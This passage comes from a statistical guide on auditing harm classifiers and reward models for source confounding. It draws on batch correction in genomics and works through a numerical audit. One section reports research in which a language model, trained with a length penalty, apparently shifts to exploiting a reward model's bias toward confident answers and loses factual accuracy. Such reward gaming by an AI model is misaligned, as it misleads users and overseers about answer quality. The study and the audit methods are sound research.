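| Fitted on training data, ignoring age | No | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| PrettYharmonize | No | 4.1 | 6.3 |

When site and age were linked, the two corrections that used the test ages seemed to improve predictions by about two years. When site and age weren't linked, the improvement almost disappeared, although the sites still differed. A researcher who saw only the linked data could easily conclude that harmonization had made the scans more informative.

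PrettYharmonize is Nieto and colleagues' own method. It corrects each test scan several times, assuming a different age each time, and a further model combines the resulting predictions. It isn't given the person's real age, but its gain also vanished when site and age were unrelated. It may therefore have been using the site to narrow down the age, which is a shortcut, though not leakage. Results on simulated scans are more reassuring. When only site effects predicted the label, an uncorrected classifier was 75% to 83% accurate and PrettYharmonize was 52% to 59% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

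The standard remedy is to split the data before correcting it. In each round of cross-validation, the auditor fits the correction on the training examples alone and applies it to the test examples without using their labels.

### Checks on data without signal

Fitting the correction inside each fold prevents leakage of test labels, but the correction can still add information about the source to the data. Suppose every prompt has 4,096 independent noise features, unrelated to harm or file. An auditor fits a correction for averages, with the label included, on the 200 prompts of the unbalanced table. A simple classifier then weights each corrected feature by the difference between its averages on harmful and harmless prompts.

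When a feature looks higher in harmful prompts by chance, the regression tends to underestimate its value for file A. Subtracting that estimate leaves new prompts from file A slightly too high on the feature, so they look slightly more harmful. Over 4,096 features, these errors put file A's new prompts about 12 standard deviations above file B's. The classifier then separates the two files almost perfectly, and because most of file A's prompts are harmful, it gets an AUC of about 0.9. Without the correction, its AUC would be 0.5.

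An auditor can catch false signal by running the complete procedure, including the correction, on data that contains no real signal. Zindler and colleagues recommend this for any analysis pipeline.

| Check | What the auditor does | What a sound procedure gives |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Replaces all features with random numbers | AUC near 0.5, and 5% of p-values below 0.05 |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffles labels within each source before correcting | AUC near 0.5 inside each source |
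| Constant inputs | Gives every example the same features | AUC near 0.5 |
| Uncorrected comparison | Adds source to the model and leaves the data alone | A similar effect and margin of error |

To test the correction on random features, the auditor keeps the real sources and labels and repeats the run perhaps 100 times. It helps to calculate the AUC both across all sources and within each one. If only the overall AUC is high, the correction is adding information about the source to the features, as in the example above. If the AUC within each source is also high, test labels are probably leaking. In a second set of runs, the auditor can add a random shift to each source to check that the correction removes it.

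Independent random numbers don't reproduce the correlations between real activations or the near-duplicates in datasets. Shuffling the labels preserves both because it leaves the real features unchanged. The auditor has to shuffle before fitting the correction, for the same reason that weakens the defence of the cancer classifiers. Shuffling within each source, as in restricted permutation, preserves the label imbalance between sources that causes the false signal.

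For activations, the equivalent of the zero counts is constant inputs. The auditor could give every example the activations from one neutral prompt, plus a little random noise because ComBat divides by each feature's spread, which would otherwise be zero. Austin and Korem's objection applies if only some features are constant, since a transformation may fill the constant ones with a summary of the others. If all of them are constant, there is nothing to summarise, so a classifier that still beats guessing must be using something the procedure added.

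The uncorrected comparison is the only one of the four that uses the real data unchanged. To test whether harm affects a score, the auditor regresses the score on both harm and source. If harm is significant only after correction, the regression is safer to rely on, as long as it allows for differences in spread. For a classifier, the auditor can train one version on corrected features and another on uncorrected features plus the source, then compare them within each held-out source that has both labels. A useful correction should improve the ranking within those sources. If it improves only the overall AUC, the classifier may just have become better at recognising sources.

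## How correction can erase or distort the property

A correction can also remove real information about the property. In the unbalanced table, harmfulness alone identifies the file nine times out of ten. If an auditor keeps correcting until the features no longer predict the file, they can no longer fully predict harm either.

### The cost of hiding the source

A short argument gives the size of the loss. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of harmful prompts in the two files, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ the shares that a classifier flags after correction. The error rate in file A, $\varepsilon_A$, is at least $|\pi_A-q_A|$, because flagging too many or too few prompts causes at least that many mistakes. The same goes for file B. Let $T$ be the total variation distance between the files' corrected features, which is the largest gap between the files in the share of prompts that any rule could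 flag. Then $q_A$ and $q_B$ differ by at most $T$, and

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B \ge |\pi_A-\pi_B|-T.$$

The best possible source classifier has a balanced accuracy of $(1+T)/2$, so the bound links how readable the source is to how accurate a harm classifier can be. For the unbalanced table, it gives:

| Best possible source classifier | Lowest possible average error on harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
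| 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% |

The first row is the limit on adversarial training described earlier. The last row means that a perfect harm classifier needs features that can identify the file at least 90% of the time. An auditor who aims for 50% source accuracy is therefore asking for a bad harm classifier. If harm is equally common in both files, the bound is zero.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of the same kind. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With $Z$ as the learned features,

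$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_A,Y_B)-d_{JS}(Z_A,Z_B)\big)^2,$$

as long as the labels differ between the files by at least as much as the features do. With the source completely hidden, this gives an average error of at least 13% for the unbalanced table. That is weaker than the 40% above, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), concludes that methods which hide the source while minimising error on the labelled data are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

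Their experiments used three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, and the frequency of each digit varied between collections. A network learned from one labelled collection while adversarial training hid which collection each image came from. In all four runs, accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the labelled collection kept improving. The decline fits the theory, but digit frequencies differed in every run, so the runs can't show how much of the decline those differences caused.

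Hiding the source of prompts can distort the property being measured even when every source has the same proportion of harmful prompts. Consider an example adapted from Zhao and colleagues. In file A, a feature runs evenly from −1 to 0, and prompts above −0.5 are harmful. In file B, it runs evenly from 1 to 2, and prompts below 1.5 are harmful. Half of each file is harmful, and the rule "harmful between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right. Adding 1 to every value in file A and subtracting 1 from every value in file B makes both run from 0 to 1, but the harmful prompts are now in the upper half of file A's range and the lower half of file B's. Any rule that classifies a value correctly in one file gets it wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. Centring each file on its own average has the same effect.

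The sources may also contain different material. If only file A contains fraud prompts, a correction that makes the files look identical must remove what identifies those prompts as fraud. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring identical distributions is too strict when two sources only partly overlap, and gives examples where ordinary training on the labelled source alone worked better.

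### Removing a direction from activations

Erasing a source direction can damage information about harm even if formatting and harm have nothing to do with each other. Suppose harm moves a prompt's activations by 2 units in one direction, and file A's formatting moves them by 3 units at right angles to it. The files' averages then differ by 3 units of formatting plus 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units of harm, because file A has more harmful prompts. The cosine of the angle between this raw difference and the harm direction is

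$$c=\frac{1.6}{\sqrt{3^2+1.6^2}}=0.47.$$

Removing the direction of the raw difference reduces the distance between harmful and harmless prompts from 2 units to $2\sqrt{1-c^2}=1.76$, a loss of 12%. An auditor can avoid this loss by estimating the difference between files separately for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, which isolates the 3-unit difference in formatting.

That doesn't help if the formatting direction partly overlaps with the harm direction. Role-play, for example, may be typical of a jailbreak dataset and also be how the jailbreaks work. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, erasing the formatting direction leaves 60% of the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. If it is 0.95, 31% is left. Fomin's projection did more damage on held-out datasets than removing random directions did, as one would expect if the directions overlapped somewhat.

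### Scoring mixing and biology separately

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, which tested 16 correction methods on 13 tasks with over 1.2 million cells. Their benchmark, scIB, scores how well the batches mix, using metrics that include versions of kBET and LISI. It also scores how much biology survives correction, including whether cells still cluster by known type, whether developing cells still form the right sequence, and whether types found in only a few batches stay distinct. The overall score weights mixing at 40% and biology at 60%.

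On the harder tasks, methods that mixed batches well often lost biological differences. One task combined lung samples from the airways and from the tissue where gas exchange happens. Cells that line blood vessels do different jobs in the two places. The methods Seurat v3 and BBKNN merged these cells across locations, while Scanorama kept them apart. Which result is better depends on whether the researcher wants a broad map of cell types or wants to study the difference in function.

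Giving a method labels helped it preserve biology, but only the differences that the labels recorded. Two methods that used cell-type labels, scGen and scANVI, preserved biology best overall. When the labels distinguished several states of one immune cell, these were the only methods to preserve states that each occurred in a single batch. But the labels for the lung's vessel cells didn't record location, and scGen in particular removed variation by location when it coincided with batch. A yes-or-no harm label has the same limitation because it doesn't distinguish kinds of harm.

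Rescaling every gene to the same spread before correction improved mixing in 79% of comparisons but worsened the preservation of biological differences in 72%. Auditors who rescale activations should therefore check the effect of rescaling separately from that of the correction.

A combined score can hide the trade-off between mixing and biology. With weights of 40% for mixing and 60% for biology, a method that scores 1.0 for mixing and 0.5 for biology gets 0.70 overall, and so does one that scores 0.4 and 0.9. Researchers still use this weighting, for example in *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers*. That atlas also rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. A score of 1 then means only that a method did best among those compared, and all of them may have lost the cells that a researcher cares about.

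### Correcting a batch effect that doesn't exist

Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, tested eight correction methods in a way that needs no knowledge of the biology. They randomly labelled half the cells in a single dataset "batch A" and the rest "batch B", then ran each method. There was no batch effect to remove, so a good method should have changed almost nothing. They repeated this 25 times per dataset, using human blood and gut cells and mouse brain and heart cells.

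The researchers compared clusters before and after correction with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. On one set of blood cells, ComBat scored 0.93, Harmony 0.92 and Seurat 0.82, while MNN, SCVI, LIGER, BBKNN and ComBat-seq scored considerably lower. Several of the clusters from SCVI and LIGER consisted mostly of cells from one imaginary batch, so the correction had created the kind of difference it was supposed to remove. For comparison, the researchers discarded half of the genetic readings from one batch in each of two datasets. Only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than this did.

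They also counted the genes that differed between two types of immune cell. They found 179 in the original data, or 154 when the model included batch, but over 800 after correction with MNN or Seurat. ComBat also produced far too many when the model included batch, even though its clusters were good. Results improved when they used the corrected data only to form clusters and then tested the genes in the original data. An auditor can similarly use corrected embeddings to group prompts by topic and uncorrected scores to compare the groups.

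Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony. It was the only method that weakened its correction where batches were already well mixed, and it performed worse when they tried to turn this behaviour off. However, a method that did nothing would get a perfect score on their test. Luecken and colleagues found that scVI, one of the worst methods in Antonsson and Melsted's test, was among the best on complex data with real batch effects, where Harmony did less well. The results are broadly compatible because the first study measures harm when there is nothing to fix and the second measures performance when there is a lot to fix, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

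An auditor can easily repeat the random split with prompts by dividing one source that seems uniform into two imaginary sources at random and applying the correction. Centring should pass this test easily, because two large random halves have nearly the same average. Adversarial training can change the features in more ways, so its result is harder to predict.

### Measuring overcorrection

Overcorrection is most likely to go unnoticed when the important cells are few and look much like the rest. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yong and colleagues that looked for rare premalignant cells, which carry mutations but closely resemble normal cells. Batch correction merged them into the clusters of normal cells they had come from. Because it also reduced the differences between batches, the correction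 would probably have received a good mixing score.

To catch this, researchers use positive controls, which are differences known to be real that should survive the correction. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation*, planted a difference by changing the activity of virus-defence genes in one type of immune cell in one batch, then checked whether each method kept the altered cells distinct. Somekh, Shen-Orr and Kohane (2019), in *Batch correction evaluation framework using a-priori gene-gene associations*, used existing knowledge instead, checking whether pairs of genes that thousands of unrelated experiments had linked still rose and fell together after correction.

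Deleting data can also create a positive control. *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data* removed the insulin-producing beta cells from four of five pancreas datasets. A method that forces the datasets to match will tend to place the remaining beta cells with other cell types. The paper's own method kept them separate, and its clusters as a whole had an adjusted Rand index of 0.93.

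Some researchers check corrections against features that should stay the same. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-informed evaluation of batch correction for single-cell omics data with overcorrection awareness*, developed RBET, a score that measures batch differences in reference genes, such as housekeeping genes, with lower scores being better. They tested it by varying one setting of Seurat, the number of neighbouring cells used to match batches, from 1 to 200. The score improved until the setting reached 3 and then got steadily worse. At 200, Seurat had split one cell type in two and merged another with part of a third. Neither kBET nor LISI showed this reversal, so a researcher relying only on them would not have known that the correction had gone too far.

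In place of reference genes, an auditor could use reference examples, such as identical requests that appear in both datasets or responses that both annotator pools have rated. If the correction first moves the two copies of a request closer together and then further apart, it is probably too strong.

Finally, some studies calculate an overcorrection score from how often cells of different types, from different batches, end up mixed together. In *scDecorr*, Sanyal, Xu and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that a higher score means less overcorrection. In their test on 216,611 immune cells, the method trVAE had the best batch-mixing score, 0.59, but an overcorrection score of only 0.40, because it had merged several distinct types of T cell. Their own method scored 0.25 for mixing and 0.82 for overcorrection. They gave overcorrection only 10% of the weight in their overall score, so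 even the worst possible result would directly lower a method's overall score by only 0.1 points.

An overcorrection score needs a mixing score beside it, because a method can avoid mixing the wrong cells by leaving the data unchanged. A mixing score also needs an overcorrection score, because a method can mix sources by discarding other information. In the most extreme case, which Zhao and colleagues mention, a representation maps every example to the same point, which removes all information about the source and everything else.

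Negative controls have the same weakness. Zhao, Song and colleagues compared two healthy liver samples, where they expected no important biological differences, and found 470 genes that seemed to differ. Correction reduced the number to 66 with scVI, 40 with Harmony and 30 with scCobra. They take this as evidence that scCobra removes noise best, but a method that erased all differences between samples, real or not, would have reduced the number to zero.

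### What can disappear from alignment data

The closest parallel to the beta cells is a category of harm that appears in only one dataset. Suppose files A and B both contain malware requests and ordinary questions, but only file B contains prompts about self-harm. A correction that makes the two files look alike has to match the self-harm prompts with something in file A, and the most similar material there may be harmless messages from unhappy users. If 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts are about self-harm and the classifier now misses all of them, its overall detection rate falls by only 2 points, and the mixing score would probably improve.

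An auditor can test for this risk in advance by repeating the beta-cell experiment. If several datasets contain fraud prompts, the auditor deletes them from all but one, applies the correction, and checks whether a classifier can still separate the remaining fraud prompts from harmless ones. If it can't, the auditor can't trust the correction on self-harm prompts that come from only one dataset.

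A similar problem arises when a different annotator pool rates each language. If one pool gives a chatbot's English answers an average of 7 out of 10 and another gives its Swahili answers an average of 5, centring the ratings by pool makes the averages equal. That is right if the Swahili pool is just stricter, but if the chatbot's Swahili answers are worse, centring erases the evidence. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. Having some bilingual annotators rate answers in both languages would help to distinguish them.

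Paired preferences avoid part of this problem, because a pool's general strictness affects both answers equally and cancels out. But if speakers of one language prefer more formal answers, a reward model that must ignore the annotator pool can't learn separate preferences for each pool.

### Correcting one bias and changing another

Reward models have several biases, and correcting one can change how much a language model exploits the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and a length penalty, which subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. They trained with four random seeds for each value of $\lambda$.

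| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for spotting correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended. The model also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes. The measured rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, didn't change significantly.

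Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting confidence in place of length. That is plausible, since a penalty on length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the loss of accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Longer answers can be better answers, so the penalty may also have removed something useful. Their classification of outcomes distinguishes these possibilities:

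| True quality after training | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They place their own result in the bottom right of the table. But length counts only as a bias in the table, so a correction that did both kinds of damage would also end up there.

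A simplified calculation shows why one bias can affect another. In the usual form of this training, a penalty of $p$ per unit of length $\phi_1$ changes the best policy from $\pi$ to

$$\pi'(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-p\,\phi_1(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ in the model's responses to a prompt, then the changes in their averages, in standard deviations, satisfy $\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=\rho\,\Delta_{\text{length}}$. With a correlation of −0.5, shortening responses by one standard deviation raises confidence by half of one. With no correlation, confidence stays the same.

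The correlation that matters is the one in the responses of the model being trained, which may differ from the one in the responses used to test the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related general result using four cases that have identical test responses, rewards, true quality and correction, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The outcomes are a successful correction, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. An auditor cannot tell the cases apart using any score calculated on the test responses, even knowing the true quality of every response.

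The problem also affects published corrections. Lamparth and colleagues applied a method that removes the correlation between reward and length to five reward models. On a set of everyday requests, the average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but that figure pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four leading models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, the corrected models still favoured longer responses, and in the four leading models this preference was stronger than before. For one of the five models, the correction lowered the accuracy of the highest-scoring responses by 3.6 points.

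They also surveyed 30 published attempts to correct reward biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these declines appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others showed that quality improved after training but did not report enough about other biases. Most of these corrections may still be worth using, since the lack of evidence doesn't show that they failed.

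They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two language models of different origins, either by selecting the best of many responses or by a short training run. The auditor then measures length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Other biases could still change unnoticed, but correlations can suggest where to look. For example, across eight language models, responses that sided with a user who was wrong were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. This suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, although the experiment found no measurable increase.

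### When to stop correcting

The auditor should choose the positive controls before applying any correction, and should not use them to fit it. A reasonable minimum is:

| Control | What must survive |
|---|---|
| Each harm category and language, including those from one source | Its separation from harmless examples in the same source |
| Subtle cases, such as harmful requests in ordinary wording | The same separation |
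| Matched pairs from one source that differ only in whether the request is harmful | The difference in score within each pair |
| One source split at random into two | Scores and nearest neighbours, almost unchanged |
| For reward models, responses chosen or trained with the corrected reward | Correctness, with no large change in other biases |

The comparisons stay within one source because even a good correction may lower a classifier's overall accuracy if the classifier had been recognising sources. Subtle cases matter because a correction can erase the property in them while preserving it in obvious cases.

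To decide how large a drop counts as a failure, the auditor can repeat the random split perhaps 25 times and measure how much the other controls vary when there is nothing to correct. Small categories need extra caution because, even if the classifier still detects every prompt, the true rate of loss could be as high as 6% with 50 prompts and about 14% with 20.

The auditor then increases the strength of the correction in steps and stops at the last step where every control still passes. If a source classifier still beats chance there, the auditor should report results for each source separately rather than correct further, because further correction would remove part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. If any control fails even at the weakest setting, the auditor shouldn't use the corrected score.

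## A complete audit worked with numbers

In this made-up example, every figure follows from a few assumptions. A developer has built a classifier for harmful prompts, and an auditor has 2,000 test prompts from two files. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a harmful prompt and $-1$ for a harmless one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a prompt from file A and $-1$ for one from file B. For 90% of the prompts, $y$ and $s$ are equal.

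| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 900 | 100 |
| File B | 100 | 900 |

The classifier receives two features of each prompt,

$$x_1 = y + e_1, \qquad x_2 = 2s + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 1 might be how dangerous the content is, and feature 2 the formatting. Formatting identifies the file more clearly than content identifies harm.

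The developer trained a linear discriminant on a large set of prompts in the same proportions. When features are uncorrelated within each label, this method weights each feature by the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. The weight for content is 2/1 = 2. For formatting, the averages are 1.6 and −1.6, and the variance is 1 from noise plus 1.44 from the mix of files, so the weight is 3.2/2.44 = 1.31. Halving both weights gives the score $x_1 + 0.656\,x_2$, and the classifier labels a prompt harmful if its score is above zero.

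### Breaking down the score

The classifier labels 91.6% of the test prompts correctly, but guessing from each prompt's file alone is right for 90%. This small gap is the first warning, though even a perfect classifier would beat that baseline by only 10 points.

Next, the auditor checks whether a prompt's source file can be identified among prompts with the same label. A source classifier that uses formatting does this with a balanced accuracy of $\Phi(2)$ = 97.7%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The auditor still has to find out whether the classifier being audited uses formatting.

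Harmful prompts from file A have an average score of 1 + 1.31 = 2.31, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.656^2}$ = 1.20. The classifier catches each one with probability $\Phi(1.93)$ = 97.3%. Harmful prompts from file B have an average score of 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, and the classifier catches each one with probability $\Phi(-0.26)$ = 39.7%. The figures for harmless prompts mirror these.

| Classifier | Original mix | Source and label agree | Source and label disagree | Balanced data |
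|---|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Both features | 91.6% | 97.3% | 39.7% | 68.5% |
| Content only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On balanced data, where file and harm are unrelated, the developer's classifier would do much worse than one that uses only content. Its AUC is 0.970 on the whole test set but 0.882 within each file, where formatting only adds noise and content alone gets 0.921.

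All of this depends on the 200 prompts for which file and label disagree. Suppose the classifier gets 79 of them right. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 33% to 46%, so its accuracy on these prompts is clearly below 50%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend this interval or a Bayesian one for small samples in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual normal approximation gives intervals that are too narrow, and it fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 prompts right, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

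These intervals treat the prompts as independent. If the 200 prompts are really 20 requests with ten paraphrases each, and results for paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval then widens to between 25% and 56%, and the auditor can no longer say that accuracy is below 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

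### Holding out one file

Suppose the auditor now runs a leave-one-source-out test by training a new discriminant on file A and testing it on file B. Every training prompt comes from file A, so formatting doesn't predict harm and gets a weight of about zero. The new classifier uses content alone. But 90% of its training prompts were harmful, so it calls a prompt harmful whenever

$$2x_1+\log 9>0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x_1>-1.10.$$

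At this threshold, it flags 98.2% of harmful prompts and 53.9% of harmless ones in each file. Balanced accuracy here means the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts.

| Measure | File A (training) | File B (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 51.3% |

The accuracy wrongly suggests that the new classifier had been recognising file A. That classifier ignores formatting entirely, and only the proportion of harmful prompts has changed, from 90% to 10%. The AUC is misleading in the other direction if the auditor takes it as evidence about the developer's classifier, which trained on both files and did learn the formatting cue. The new classifier had no chance to learn that cue because it trained on only one file. To detect a cue that distinguishes sources, the held-out test needs at least three sources,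 so that each round trains on two or more.

The drop in accuracy is easy to repair by moving the threshold to +1.10, to match file B's proportion of harmful prompts. This raises accuracy from 51.3% to 93.0%, although calling every prompt in file B harmless would score 90%. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, saw the same pattern in 30 medical-imaging tasks. Thresholds tuned at one disease rate no longer suited another, while AUC and balanced accuracy held steady. Their remedy needs only an estimate of the new rate, but it assumes that examples with a given label look the same in both datasets. In this example, prompts with the same label differ in formatting between the files, though not in content, so changing the threshold wouldn't repair the developer's classifier.

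A change in prevalence alone can't change a classifier's false-alarm rate, so an auditor can compare false-alarm rates to check whether prevalence is a sufficient explanation. In the example, the new classifier flags 53.9% of harmless prompts in both files. By contrast, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) held out whole domains, such as banking or email, when testing detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an AI agent's tool calls. One detector's false-alarm rate was at most 32% in each domain when training included that domain, and at least 50% when it didn't.

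It also helps to train a classifier on part of the held-out source and test it on the rest. In the constructed example, training on file B gives the same AUC as training on file A, 0.921, so training on file A lost nothing. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark, their AUCs on a second were between 0.47 and 0.52, but training within the second benchmark raised them to between 0.74 and 0.996. The detectors could therefore learn to rank the second benchmark's examples, but not by training on the first.

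### What the alerts would be worth

Suppose the developer's classifier runs on a platform where 2% of prompts are harmful, half the prompts have each file's formatting, and formatting has nothing to do with harm. It catches 68.5% of harmful prompts and flags 31.5% of harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.685}{0.02\times0.685+0.98\times0.315}=4.3\%.$$

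Its precision on the test set was 91.6%. An auditor who adjusted for the lower rate of harmful prompts but not for the formatting cue would predict a precision of 18%. Content alone would give 9.8%, so most of the drop in precision comes from the rarity of harmful prompts. Low precision alone therefore doesn't indicate a source problem. At the same 2% rate, one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

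### Correcting the features

The developer could respond by subtracting each file's average from both features, without using the labels, and then retraining the classifier. File A's averages are 0.8 for content and 2 for formatting, and file B's are −0.8 and −2. After the subtraction, formatting is pure noise, as intended, but content becomes $y-0.8s+e_1$, which has lost part of the harm signal.

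| Correction | Original mix | Source and label agree | Source and label disagree | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 97.3% | 39.7% | 68.5% |
| Centring without labels | 61.8% | 57.9% | 96.4% | 77.2% |
| Source effects estimated with labels | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Centring without labels overcorrects. Accuracy on the original mix drops well below the 90% achievable from the file name alone. But on balanced data, with the same averages subtracted, the centred classifier beats the uncorrected one. Its AUC within each file is 0.921. Subtracting a constant from a whole file doesn't change the order of the prompts in it, so centring only harms comparisons between files.

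The developer can instead fit a regression of each feature on both harm and file. With enough data, the estimated effect of file is zero on content and 2 in either direction on formatting. Subtracting only these effects leaves content unchanged, and the retrained classifier is right 84.1% of the time in every group. The classifier is better, but its accuracy on the original mix has fallen by 7.5 points, so anyone who judged the corrections by that accuracy would choose to make none.

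Including the labels has a cost that accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the auditor corrects the 2,000 test prompts in this way and then compares the harmful and harmless averages of some feature, ignoring the file. By the formulas of Nygaard and colleagues, the effective sample size is 180, but the later comparison assumes 500. For two equal files in which source and label agree with probability $p$, the ratio is

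$$\frac{\nu}{\nu_0}=4p(1-p),$$

which is 0.36 when $p$ is 0.9. The true standard error is 0.075, but the comparison reports 0.045, and its "95%" interval contains the true difference only 76% of the time.

### Four verdicts

The auditor can turn these results into a verdict in three steps.

1. Count the examples of each label in each source. If no source contains both labels, the data cannot tell.
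2. Estimate how far source shifts the score among examples with the same label, with a 95% interval. If the whole interval lies within a tolerance chosen in advance, the verdict is that the audit detected no reliance, at a stated power. If the interval lies partly inside the tolerance and partly outside, the data cannot tell.
3. If the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, calculate accuracy where source and label disagree, giving harmful and harmless examples equal weight. An interval wholly above 50% means that the property is present but the score is inflated. One wholly below 50% means that the classifier relies on source. If the interval includes 50%, source affects the score but the data cannot tell which of these two verdicts applies.

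In the example, source and harm affect the score equally at 50%. With more than two sources, the examples that disagree are harmful ones from mostly harmless sources and harmless ones from mostly harmful sources. A badly placed threshold can obscure the result of the third step, so the auditor should also check how often a harmful example from a mostly harmless source scores higher than a harmless one from a mostly harmful source. For the developer's classifier, this happens 36% of the time.

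Four constructed classifiers show how the rules work. The second gives formatting a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.656. The fourth was trained and tested on files where every prompt in A is harmful and every prompt in B is harmless.

| Classifier | Original mix | Source and label disagree | Balanced data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 91.6% | 39.7% | 68.5% | Relies on source |
| Less weight on formatting | 90.3% | 68.6% | 80.7% | Property present but score inflated |
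| Content only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | No reliance detected |
| Fully separated files | 98.7% | No examples | Unknown | Data cannot tell |

The first two scores are barely a point apart, but on balanced data the classifiers differ by 12 points. Spisak's confounder tests would not distinguish them, because both classifiers' outputs depend on the file and on harm. The highest score comes from the least informative data. If someone collected the missing prompts, the fourth classifier would get only 9% of them right, but the original test set could not reveal that.

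For the content-only classifier, the auditor has to say how large an effect the audit could have missed. If the score's standard deviation within each group is 1, the smallest shift that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% power is

$$\delta=\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{\nu}}.$$

With an effective sample size of 180, that is 0.21 standard deviations. With a tenth as many prompts, it would be 0.66. The auditor can choose a tolerance by calculating how much a shift would change the score. A shift of 0.25 between files would make this classifier's accuracy on the original mix about 2.4 points higher than on balanced data. If the auditor accepts that difference, 2,000 prompts would give a clean classifier a good chance of passing, while 200 would nearly always give an inconclusive result.

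"No reliance detected" doesn't mean that a classifier works, since one that guesses at random would also pass. The auditor must therefore report the AUC within each source alongside the verdict. As with the confounder tests, they should also repeat the second step within levels of severity and topic before going on to the third.

### What a report should disclose

Medical researchers have a reporting standard for this kind of evaluation called TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for studies that predict a diagnosis or outcome using data from several hospitals, regions or earlier studies. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 statisticians, doctors, journal editors and other specialists while drafting it, and published it in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. The items include the sample size and number of outcomes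 in each source, which together make up the source-by-label table, and performance with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each source.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or failure rates, typically without a confidence interval.

TRIPOD-Cluster doesn't ask how a model does where source and label disagree, or how well source alone would do. Abbasi and colleagues' recommendations fill some other gaps, particularly on thresholds and rare attacks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, adds questions about statistical power, so *Evaluation Cards* is useful for the second step above. Drawing on all three, and on the worked example, an audit report should disclose:

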